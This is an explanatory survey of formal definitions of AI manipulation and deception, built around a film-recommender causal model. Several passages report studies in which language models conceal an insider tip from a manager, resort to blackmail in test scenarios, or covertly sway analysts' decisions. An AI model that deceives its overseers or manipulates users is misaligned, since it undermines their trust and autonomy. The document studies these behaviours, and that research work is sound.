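# Formal definitions of AI manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and the baseline for harm

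## What a definition of manipulation has to decide

Manipulation is a kind of influence over what a person believes, wants or does. The word is usually a criticism, and people contrast it with giving someone good reasons. Manipulation has become a technical problem because software now chooses much of what people watch and read, and often learns by trial and error which choices raise a score such as clicks or viewing time. Some of the influence this software learns to exert is useful to the person, and some looks like manipulation. AI safety researchers have tried to state the difference exactly, mostly with the mathematics of cause and effect, but they disagree about where it lies.

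Suppose a streaming service's algorithm offers a viewer one film. The viewer likes either comedy or drama, and the algorithm can infer which from past viewing. It can offer a comedy, a drama, or an addictive film that the viewer will watch whatever their taste. The algorithm earns a reward of 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise. Offering the film that suits the viewer always earns a reward of 1, and so does offering the addictive film.

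*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) works through this example for online content in general, calling the taste-matching rule "helpful" and the addictive rule "manipulative". Most readers will agree with these labels. But the viewer watches and the reward is the same in both cases, so a definition of manipulation has to distinguish the two rules by something other than the reward.

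### Four conditions and three further choices

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, went through the definitions on offer in philosophy and computer science and found that they draw on four ingredients:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
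- Covertness: the person is, to some degree, unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues present incentive, intent, covertness and harm as axes along which definitions differ, and published definitions leave some of them out. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, and does not require a bad outcome. On this view, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, whether or not the benefit to them justifies it.

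*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes almost the opposite approach in its definition for language models, which requires no intent and centres on benefit to the system. A system manipulates a person if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, as measured by its training objective, because their rational deliberation was bypassed, they adopted a faulty state of mind, or the system attached a penalty to refusal. The paper acknowledges that this includes a joke that works by briefly planting a false belief.

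The addictive film probably counts as manipulation under the 2021 definition, if addictive films bypass deliberation. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, whether it counts depends on what the viewer knows about the film and on whether an algorithm can have intentions.

Three choices remain after the conditions have been picked. The first is the baseline for "worse off". The viewer's evening might be worse than one without recommendations but better than one under a rival's algorithm. The second is endorsement, or whose judgement of the outcome counts. The viewer may object to the addictive film beforehand, be glad of it afterwards, and hold a third opinion on sober reflection. The third is whether to exempt influence that passes through the person's own reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention software that learns the best order in which to set mathematics exercises. It has an incentive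 to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not. If a definition counts all incentivised influence as manipulation, it includes this software along with the addictive film, so anyone writing a definition must either accept that result or find a principled way to exempt the software.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by how the influence works. Persuading someone means offering reasons they can evaluate, while coercing them means constraining their options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Both are normally done openly. The streaming service would be persuading if it explained why tonight's drama deserves two hours, and coercing if it took every other film off the menu. A coercer relies on the victim's reasoning and leaves it intact, whereas a manipulator, on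 most accounts, interferes with it.

Papers use "persuasion" in different senses, so their experiments are easy to misread. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, use it for any influence that aims to change beliefs or behaviour. They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and call the kind that gives reasons "rational persuasion". A measured "persuasive" effect in their sense may therefore include manipulation.

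Defining manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs give most smokers no new information and work on their feelings, but few people would call a health warning manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) adds the example of dressing up for a job interview. A suit worn for one day is poor evidence of what a candidate is like, but interviewers respond to it anyway.

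Deception has the sharpest formal definition of the group. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it in three parts. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The definition explains belief and intention through behaviour, so it can be applied without examining an agent's internal workings. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting, meaning that if the outcome had been certain anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the agent.

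The paper's worked example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only those who retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by defending, where retreating would earn it 1. Its defence meets all three conditions for deception, even though it says nothing false. First, it defends in order to stop the attack, and would retreat if the opponent were sure to hold off. Second, the opponent acts as it would on seeing a strong signaller, and would have attacked on seeing a weak one, so it falsely believes the signaller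 is strong. Third, the signaller knows it is weak, so it does not share that belief.

Susser and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can influence desires and emotions without changing beliefs. For example, the model of the film recommender contains no proposition for the viewer to be wrong about, so the recommender is not deceptive under the three-part definition, however bad the addictive rule may be.

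Someone can also manipulate you with true statements. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person who does not want you to board a plane and accurately tells you about recent crashes. If you conclude that your flight is unusually dangerous, and the speaker does not believe that, all three conditions for deception may hold. If you still judge the odds correctly but are too frightened to fly, you have no false belief, so only a concept broader than deception covers the case.

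### The film case as a causal model

Most of the formal work uses one family of models, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) sets out in the form that later papers adopt. The simpler model, the causal influence diagram, is a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. It has three kinds of node. A decision node (a square) is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A utility node (a diamond) is what the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave it. A chance node (a circle), which *Agent Incentives* calls a structure node, is any other variable. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually drawn dashed or dotted, represents information the agent has when it chooses.

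The film recommender needs four nodes.

| Variable | Node | Possible values | What fixes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, the viewer's taste | chance | comedy, drama | a fair coin flip |
| *D*, the film on offer | decision | comedy, drama, addictive | the algorithm's policy |
| *H*, the viewer's response | chance | watch, not watch | "watch" if *D* matches *X* or *D* is addictive |
| *U*, the reward | utility | 1, 0 | 1 if the viewer watches |

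In the diagram, taste is on the left. A dashed arrow runs from it to the offer because the algorithm has access to the viewer's taste, and a solid arrow runs from it to the response because taste affects whether the viewer watches. Solid arrows also run from the offer to the response and from the response to the reward. The diagram shows what can influence what, and contains no numbers.

Adding the last column of the table turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model. The model consists of the graph, a function for every variable except the decision, a set of outside random factors (here only the coin flip), and a probability distribution over those factors. The agent supplies the decision's function, called its policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. A "setting" is one full outcome of the random factors. A setting and a policy together determine the value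 of every variable.

A policy of always offering comedy earns 0.5 on average, since half of all viewers prefer drama. Matching each viewer's taste earns 1, and so does always offering the addictive film. Strictly, there are four optimal policies rather than the two Ward and colleagues describe, since the algorithm could also match one group's taste and give the other group the addictive film.

An intervention is a change to the model from outside. The simplest kind, written do(*D* = addictive), replaces a variable's function with a constant and cuts the arrows that lead into it, so the film is addictive whatever the viewer's taste. A softer kind substitutes a different function. Ward and colleagues use one to model a viewer whom addictive content does not tempt, by letting the viewer's choice *H* equal "watch" only when the film *D* matches their taste *X*. Then the addictive policy earns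 nothing, while the taste-matching policy still earns 1. The two policies tie in the original model only because addictive content tempts the viewer.

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in the same setting if something had been different. Suppose a viewer who likes comedy watched an addictive film that an algorithm offered. Had the algorithm offered a drama instead, the same viewer, with the same taste, would not have watched it. Every formal treatment of intent and harm relies on this kind of comparison between what happened and what would have happened.

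Some counterfactuals are nested. Everitt and colleagues give the example of posts that affect both a user's opinions and the user's clicks, and ask how many clicks the actual post would get if the user held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Counterfactuals like this isolate the part of an effect that comes from changing someone's opinions. Instrumental control incentives, the usual formal version of the incentive condition, rely on such counterfactuals.

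The model of the film recommender has no arrow from the film to the viewer's taste, so in it the algorithm can exploit a taste but cannot change one. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a model of a real recommender needs that arrow. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a variable for the interests behind the clicks, and because what people read can change their interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the interests that follow. In the film case, this means adding the viewer's taste tomorrow, with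 an arrow into it from tonight's film. One can then ask whether the algorithm gains by changing the viewer's taste.

Everyone who starts from the same graph reaches the same verdict, but someone has to decide what goes in the graph. Carroll and colleagues point out that the right nodes and arrows for a given system are often ambiguous, and that the system may not represent the world in units that match a person's "beliefs" and "preferences". Ward and colleagues add that a model can describe either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be, and the two can yield different answers about intent.

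### Why an exact definition, and why no agreed one

Developers, testers and lawmakers all need a definition that can settle particular cases. To train a model not to manipulate, developers must be able to identify which outputs to penalise. Testers must first decide what to measure. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success, so a model could look bad on one measure and acceptable on the other. Lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act relies partly on outcome, and prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

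The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, separates manipulation from rational persuasion in roughly the usual way: manipulation influences someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. It calls the distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The same problem affects the remedies it describes. Monitoring a model for manipulative outputs requires a definition of manipulation, and training a model to respect people's autonomy requires choosing between what users want now and what they would want given time to reflect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), on systems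 that act on a user's behalf, reports that current frameworks do not reliably separate beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

Part of the disagreement predates AI. Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey gives familiar cases that each account handles badly. The trickery account fits Iago's treatment of Othello but has trouble with nagging, while the reverse is true of the pressure account. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, conclude that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and Cohen holds that influence ranges from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation with no boundary in between.

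If Cohen is right, any formal definition of manipulation is partly a stipulation, though it may still be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition, but thinks an approximate one is good enough to support a legal right against manipulation. How broad the definition should be depends on its purpose. *Alignment of Language Agents* deliberately defines manipulation broadly so as to catch every borderline case, including those that benefit the person. If the same definition were used to decide what a model may do, it would restrict much that people want from these systems. Bengio and colleagues expect that rules against manipulation will also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

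## Incentive and intent

The instrumental control incentive, a concept that Everitt and colleagues introduced, makes the incentive condition exact. Start from a policy that earns the highest possible expected reward. Give one variable the value it would have had under some other decision, leave the rest of the policy's effects as they are, and see what reward results. If the expected reward changes, whichever optimal policy one starts from, the variable carries an instrumental control incentive. With *d* for the other decision, the condition on a variable *Z* is

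E[*U* with *Z* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where both expectations take the agent's observations as given.

For a viewer who likes drama, every optimal policy offers either the drama or the addictive film, the viewer watches, and the reward is 1. If the viewer responded to that offer as they would have to a comedy, they would not watch and the reward would fall to 0, so the response carries an instrumental control incentive. The viewer's taste does not, because no offer changes it in this model.

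Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the utility through that variable. A path doesn't guarantee the incentive, which also depends on the model's probabilities and utilities. If every viewer watched whatever was on, for example, the path from offer to response to reward would still exist, but the algorithm would gain nothing by its choice of film.

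In Everitt and colleagues' example of posts and clicks, the opinions a user starts with affect the clicks, but the posts come too late to change those opinions, so there is no incentive to influence them. There is an incentive to influence the opinions the user holds after reading the posts. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would lead to more clicks.

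The film model needs a second evening to show the same thing. A new variable records the viewer's habit, which is "hooked" if tonight's film was addictive and "not hooked" otherwise. A hooked viewer always comes back tomorrow, any other viewer comes back with probability 0.5, and each return adds 1 to the reward. Matching the viewer's taste now earns 1.5 on average, and showing the addictive film earns 2. If the system follows the addictive policy but the habit is set to what it would have been after a suitable film, the average reward drops from 2 to 1.5, so the viewer's habit carries an instrumental control incentive.

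The condition requires only that the two rewards differ, so it can hold whether the incentive is to hook viewers or to avoid hooking them. If hooked viewers burned out and never returned, the best policy would be to match tastes, and hooking someone would lower the reward from 1.5 to 1. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on the habit, but it would be an incentive to avoid hooking viewers.

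### Where incentive and manipulation come apart

A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues say this can happen because of limited data, insufficient training, low capacity, or chance. A system may also plan over too short a period. A recommender probably cannot radicalise anyone with a single post, but one that optimises over many posts might find a sequence that does.

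A system could manipulate people without having an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues imagine an untrained network whose random weights happen to make it change people's beliefs about some topic reliably and covertly, while reasoning about its effect on their minds. It has no objective, so no influence can raise its reward, but the people it influences are no better off for that. Such a network is extremely improbable. A more realistic example is a language model that has learned only to predict the next word of internet text, which can reproduce the manipulative tactics in that text. Its training loss depends on the text and not on how any reader reacts, so a diagram of its training would contain no path through a reader.

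An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but it is still a useful warning sign at the design stage, before there is any behaviour to examine.

### Benefit in place of intent

*Alignment of Language Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and five colleagues at DeepMind, defines manipulation by what happens in the exchange rather than by what the training setup rewards. The person's response must benefit the system and must result from bypassed deliberation, a faulty state of mind or pressure. The paper accepts any of these three causes because each matches a philosophical account of manipulation that misses some cases on its own. It also says it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation.

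Benefit can mean a better score on the training objective or, if the model has learned a different goal from the one its designers trained it on, progress towards the goal it learned. The condition is meant to separate manipulation from error. Designers cannot eliminate every error, but they control what benefits the system, so they may be able to remove the incentive to manipulate.

In the film case, both the addictive film and the suitable film lead the viewer to respond in a way that benefits the algorithm, so whether the addictive film counts as manipulation depends entirely on whether it bypasses deliberation. In the case of the next-word predictor, the training loss does not fall when a user gives in to a guilt trip that the model copied from the internet, so the episode counts as error unless the model has acquired a goal of its own. Because the benefit condition applies to each response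 separately, an accident that happens to benefit the system still satisfies it.

The paper leaves intent out for both philosophical and practical reasons. Marcia Baron had argued that even a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. The paper also reports no known way to express mathematically that an AI system is trying to do something. It adds that asking the system would not help, because there is no way to tell whether to trust its answer.

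The paper calls the breadth of its definition a "notable downside" because the definition covers stories that play on the emotions, entertainment with unexpected plot twists, and graphic warnings about smoking. A system might avoid being classed as manipulative by making clear that it is providing entertainment.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

Three years later Ward and colleagues offered a mathematical account of intent. It uses the test described under deception, by which an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been certain anyway. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. He foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it, because he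 would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with a reference policy π̂, something else the agent could have done. It fixes a set of variables *Y*, in a set of settings *W*, at the values they take under π. The agent intentionally causes those values in those settings if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed in *W*]

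and no smaller choice of variables or settings would do. This last requirement excludes side effects such as the destruction of the car. It also excludes lucky outcomes, since there is no need to fix what would have happened under the reference policy too. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so an agent cannot intend an effect that it does not know it can cause.

In the original film model, with one evening and a viewer equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, the reference policy "always offer comedy" earns 0.5. If the response of viewers who prefer drama is fixed at "watch", this policy earns 1, as much as either of the optimal policies.

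| Policy | Reference policy | Reward of policy | Reward of reference | Reference with watching fixed for drama lovers | What the policy intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match taste | always comedy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | that drama lovers watch |
| always addictive | always comedy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | that drama lovers watch |
| always addictive | match taste | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| match taste | always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |

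The first two rows exclude comedy lovers because they would have watched under the reference policy anyway. If the reference were "always offer drama", the rows would include comedy lovers and exclude drama lovers. With either reference, the helpful rule and the addictive rule are classified the same way, so an intention to make people watch does not distinguish them.

Comparing the two rules with each other does not help either. Both earn 1, so the reference rule already does as well with no outcomes fixed, and the smallest set of outcomes needed to close the gap is empty. This correctly describes a tie, but it does not identify what is wrong with the addictive rule.

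An intended change to the viewer could separate the rules, but only if the viewer's state is a variable in the model, as it is in the two-evening version. There the addictive rule earns 2 and the taste-matching rule earns 1.5. If the taste-matching rule is the reference and the habit is fixed at "hooked" for the viewers who would not otherwise have come back, the reference also earns 2, so the addictive rule intends to hook those viewers. Hooking the viewers who would have returned anyway is a side effect. The taste-matching rule never changes anyone's habit, so it does not intend any change of habit, whatever the reference.

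The result depends on tomorrow's viewing counting towards the reward. If the algorithm earned only tonight's reward, the addictive film would hook just as many viewers, but nothing would connect the habit to the utility, so the habit would be unintended under the definition, as in the example of Alice's car. Ward and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from the decision through that outcome to the utility. This is also the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive.

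An incentive depends on what every optimal policy would gain or lose, while intention concerns the policy the agent actually follows. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, merge the two for practical purposes. If an agent has an incentive over some part of the world and influences it, they treat the influence as intentional. This suits their aim of training agents with no incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to influence badly. They warn that an agent trained this way may still affect those beliefs systematically as a side effect.

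### Rival accounts of intent

Ward and colleagues built on a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an outcome if it means to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best of those possible under its policy. Suppose viewers sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward, but the algorithm can't cause them to fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, it intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result, that it intends only the watching it causes, which seems clearly right.

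Hal Ashton's definition of intent comes from criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Ashton also thinks any good definition should allow for indirect intent. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even without wanting them.

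Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intent, and for manipulation this may be their most important disagreement with Ashton. An algorithm might predict that its films will hook viewers, gain nothing from hooking them, and show the films anyway. It would not intend to hook them in Ward and colleagues' sense, but a lawyer applying the idea of indirect intent could say that it did.

### Acting as if

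The 2023 preprint of Carroll and colleagues' paper proposed a definition that combines incentive, intent and covertness. A system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person intentionally and covertly. The "as if" covers an untrained network that has no incentive but behaves like a system that does. The definition doesn't require harm, so it counts some well-meant nudges as manipulation.

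The weakness of incentive-based definitions is that almost any behaviour fits some incentive. One can always write down an objective that assigns 1 to the behaviour and 0 to everything else, and the system will look as if it were pursuing it. The preprint suggests counting only objectives that are much simpler than the behaviour they explain. It considers a recommender that is a lookup table, a fixed list of what to show in each situation. If the table covertly influences every user across varied settings, a simple objective such as engagement explains the pattern, and the system counts as manipulative. If it influences one person in one setting and is otherwise random, the objective would have to single out that setting, making it about as complicated as the behaviour itself, so the system probably does not count.

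The published version keeps the analysis of the four conditions but drops the definition without replacing it. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations with language models, still credits the paper with defining manipulation as strategic, covert influence that overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's predefined goals. The preprint's definition does not mention deliberation.

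The word "intentionally" in the preprint raises the question of whether a system must plan to have intentions. Carroll and colleagues tie intent to reasoning or planning, but many systems that learn by trial and error have no model of the world to plan with. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that these systems can still have intentions. It starts from a finding that ordinary people say an agent intended a result if the agent's attitude towards the result caused that result, and it treats the system's reward function as such an attitude. On that view, a recommender could intend to hook viewers without representing their future.

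### Testing language models for intent

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, which testers can apply without knowing the system's goals. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome counts as intended. The two versions agree when the system always finds the best policy and switches from its usual one only for a strictly better reward.

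Trials on GPT-4, a model from 2023, show how the test works. Researchers told the model to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may have realized what it was translating only when the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless.

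The same difficulty affects newer models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing the context easily changes what a language model believes, and that models readily treat a described situation as a role to play. A tester who alters the prompt cannot easily tell whether the model's beliefs have changed or it is playing a role.

A model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of its intent. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied four models in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail, and repeatedly regenerated parts of their written reasoning to measure how much each kind of sentence affected the decision. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect and were the easiest kind to remove. They look more like rationalisations than causes, so a reader who took them as evidence of intent would have identified the wrong motive.

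Another approach looks for intent in patterns of error. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances, which was either complete or missing a link. Their "Deceptive Intention Score" measures how much more often a model answers one kind of puzzle correctly than the other, after correcting for any general preference for "yes" or "no". They interpret a large gap as a sign of a hidden objective. They concede that the score alone cannot distinguish a lie from a systematic mistake, and pair it with a measure of whether the model contradicts its own answer to an easier question.

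Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model may simply be worse at one kind of puzzle, and that nobody has shown what it would gain by misleading the user. The objection seems right, because both measures concern how a model's answers vary, and neither involves an outcome the answers might be meant to bring about.

Shkolnikov's own experiments come closer to testing for reasons. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, played a trading agent that had acted on an insider tip. When asked whether it had received non-public information, the agent could admit or deny the tip. The manager reading the report already knew about the tip in one condition but not in the other. Her knowing made the suspected goal of misleading her impossible to achieve, which roughly reverses Ward and colleagues' test, where the suspected goal is certain to be achieved.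 Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. At least part of the preference therefore depended on whether the answer could mislead her.

The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. An exploratory comparison adds to the doubt about the models' intent. Telling the agent to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would forfeit the gains, though the increase was smaller than when concealment preserved them.

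Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments can show that misleading someone matters to a model's choice, but not where the objective came from, because a prompt or the training data could have supplied it. The objective's origin may not matter for a definition of manipulation, and bears more on who is to blame. Ward and colleagues' definition, for example, also applies to a goal that someone typed into the prompt.

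### What intent adds and what it costs

The main argument for requiring intent is that it excludes accidents. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, which looks like deceit, but the program picks the false report by chance, not because it misleads. Language models can produce something similar, because they usually pick words partly at random. In Shkolnikov's tests, when the sampling method allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, often even though the model had rated the true answer higher. Intent also helps with prediction, because a system that influences people for a reason, unlike one that does so by accident, can be expected to keep doing it when circumstances change.

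Intent is hard to measure, and it becomes harder when the task moves from one controlled experiment to monitoring a product. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tried to detect "hidden intentions", such as covert advertising or emotional pressure, in text from models that they had set up to display them openly. Even under these easy conditions, simple classifiers did badly when an intention appeared in an unfamiliar context. For several categories, their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, fell below 0.15. Using language models as judges did not solve the problem, even when the judges were more capable.

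Detection is even harder when manipulation is rare. If one reply in a thousand is manipulative, and a detector catches every manipulative reply but also flags 1% of the others, only about one flag in eleven will be correct.

Researchers have responded to the difficulty in different ways. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution in using words like "deception" when experiments cannot establish that a model privately held an accurate view while it misled someone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause it. That is easier to check, since designers leave documents. But it examines the designers' reasons instead of the system's, so it misses the case that worries Carroll and colleagues most, in which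 a system learns to manipulate although nobody wanted it to.

According to Carroll and colleagues, most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, because it is so hard to prove, although courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. Some financial regulators require intent for market manipulation, but the UK's rules do not.

Requiring intent makes most sense for assigning blame or for supporting a claim that a model is pursuing a goal. For monitoring, a requirement that the influence recur across many people and settings would be easier to check and would exclude many of the same cases. It excludes the coin-flipping program's occasional lie and the lookup table that misleads one person once. It still covers systematic side effects, such as the habits of viewers hooked by an algorithm that is not rewarded for hooking them, which is an advantage if the aim is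 to protect viewers.

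## Covertness: what the person must be unaware of

A system that openly makes a good argument can still have an incentive to change someone's mind and intend to do so. Many writers therefore distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by its covertness, which concerns the person's awareness rather than the system's incentive or intent.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the idea that manipulation is a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is not consciously aware of it, or if it undermines the assumptions that people normally rely on to work out what is affecting them. The authors' shorter article from the same year includes the targeting of weaknesses in its definition of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* treats targeting and exploiting weaknesses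 as the way a hidden influence works, and strictly requires only that the influence be deliberately hidden.

Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of you until you take one. Another group knows that you worry about your weight and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, so you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be covert, so they count only the second group as manipulating you, even though you would agree that not drinking is the better result. You knew what the first group was doing, so you could weigh it or resist it. But you thought the decision not to drink was your own, and you would feel played if you found out why the articles had appeared.

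Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Uber. Its maps of rider demand mixed current demand with predictions, which misled drivers about where they could earn more, and they call that manipulative. Uber also queued up the next ride before the current one ended, and told drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an earnings target. These tactics also exploit known weaknesses, but drivers could see them, so the paper classes them as pressure. If Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due, they could count as manipulation.

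On this account, an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, just as deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief. Outsiders can rarely establish whether an attempt succeeded, so the paper mostly assesses "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

### Awareness and assent

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Laid out in steps, with the unstated third premise added, their argument is:

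1. If a person is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it, it is persuasion.
2. If a person is aware of an influence and does not assent to it, it is coercion.
3. Neither persuasion nor coercion is manipulation.
4. So if an influence is manipulation, the person is unaware of it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it makes unawareness necessary for manipulation, not sufficient. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation. You may not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse is not manipulating you.

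The first premise is doubtful if persuasion means influence by reasons a person can weigh. Carroll and colleagues themselves suggest that someone could ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. Suppose it does so with daily streaks, which work because people hate to break a run. The user knows this and is happy with it, but has received no new reason to study. Assent seems to make the influence acceptable without turning it into persuasion. The conclusion can still hold, since it requires only that influence with informed assent is not manipulation.

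The second premise is harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. But a person can see through a tactic, resent it and still have several acceptable choices, and withholding assent removes none of them. By the paper's own definition, then, some influence is open and unwelcome but not coercive. The best-known objections to the covertness condition are based on influence of this kind.

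### Unaware of what?

The argument also leaves open what the person must be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues mention a system's decision procedure, its training and the fact that it is operating, and doubt that any answer will suit every context. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether the hidden part must be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was generated. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a definition of subliminal techniques that covers unawareness of the attempt to influence, of how it works or of its effects. Together, these lists give five candidates: that a system is acting, its aim, its technique, its effect on the person and how it was trained.

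People can be unaware of one of these and know about another. In a field experiment on Reddit's debating forum r/ChangeMyView, undisclosed AI accounts argued with users, who did not know that an AI system was acting. The researchers halted the experiment after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments the accounts left.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) hid the aim instead. Participants chose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the products were sponsored.

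*AI Imperceptibly Manipulates Our Decisions*, a Russian-language article on the news site Obozrevatel (2026), describes an Anthropic study showing how little people may know about an AI's influence on them. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farm advice programme, making four decisions that each had two defensible options. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue persuasively without distorting the data. Analysts chose its option 86% of the time. Those who had first preferred the other option switched in 60% of cases, while those whose agent agreed with them switched in only 6%. Afterwards 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, yet the agent had swayed them about as much as it had swayed the rest.

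Suppose an energy company's chatbot carries an AI label and a notice that the company uses it to sell fixed-price contracts. The chatbot describes a contract as a way to avoid losing £200 a year rather than a way to save £200, because the company trained it on sales and talk of losses sold more. Everything it says is true, and a customer signs up without noticing the framing.

| What the person must be unaware of | The customer's position | Is the influence covert? |
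|---|---|---|
| that a system is acting | knows from the label | no |
| its aim | knows from the notice | no |
| its technique | has not noticed the framing | yes |
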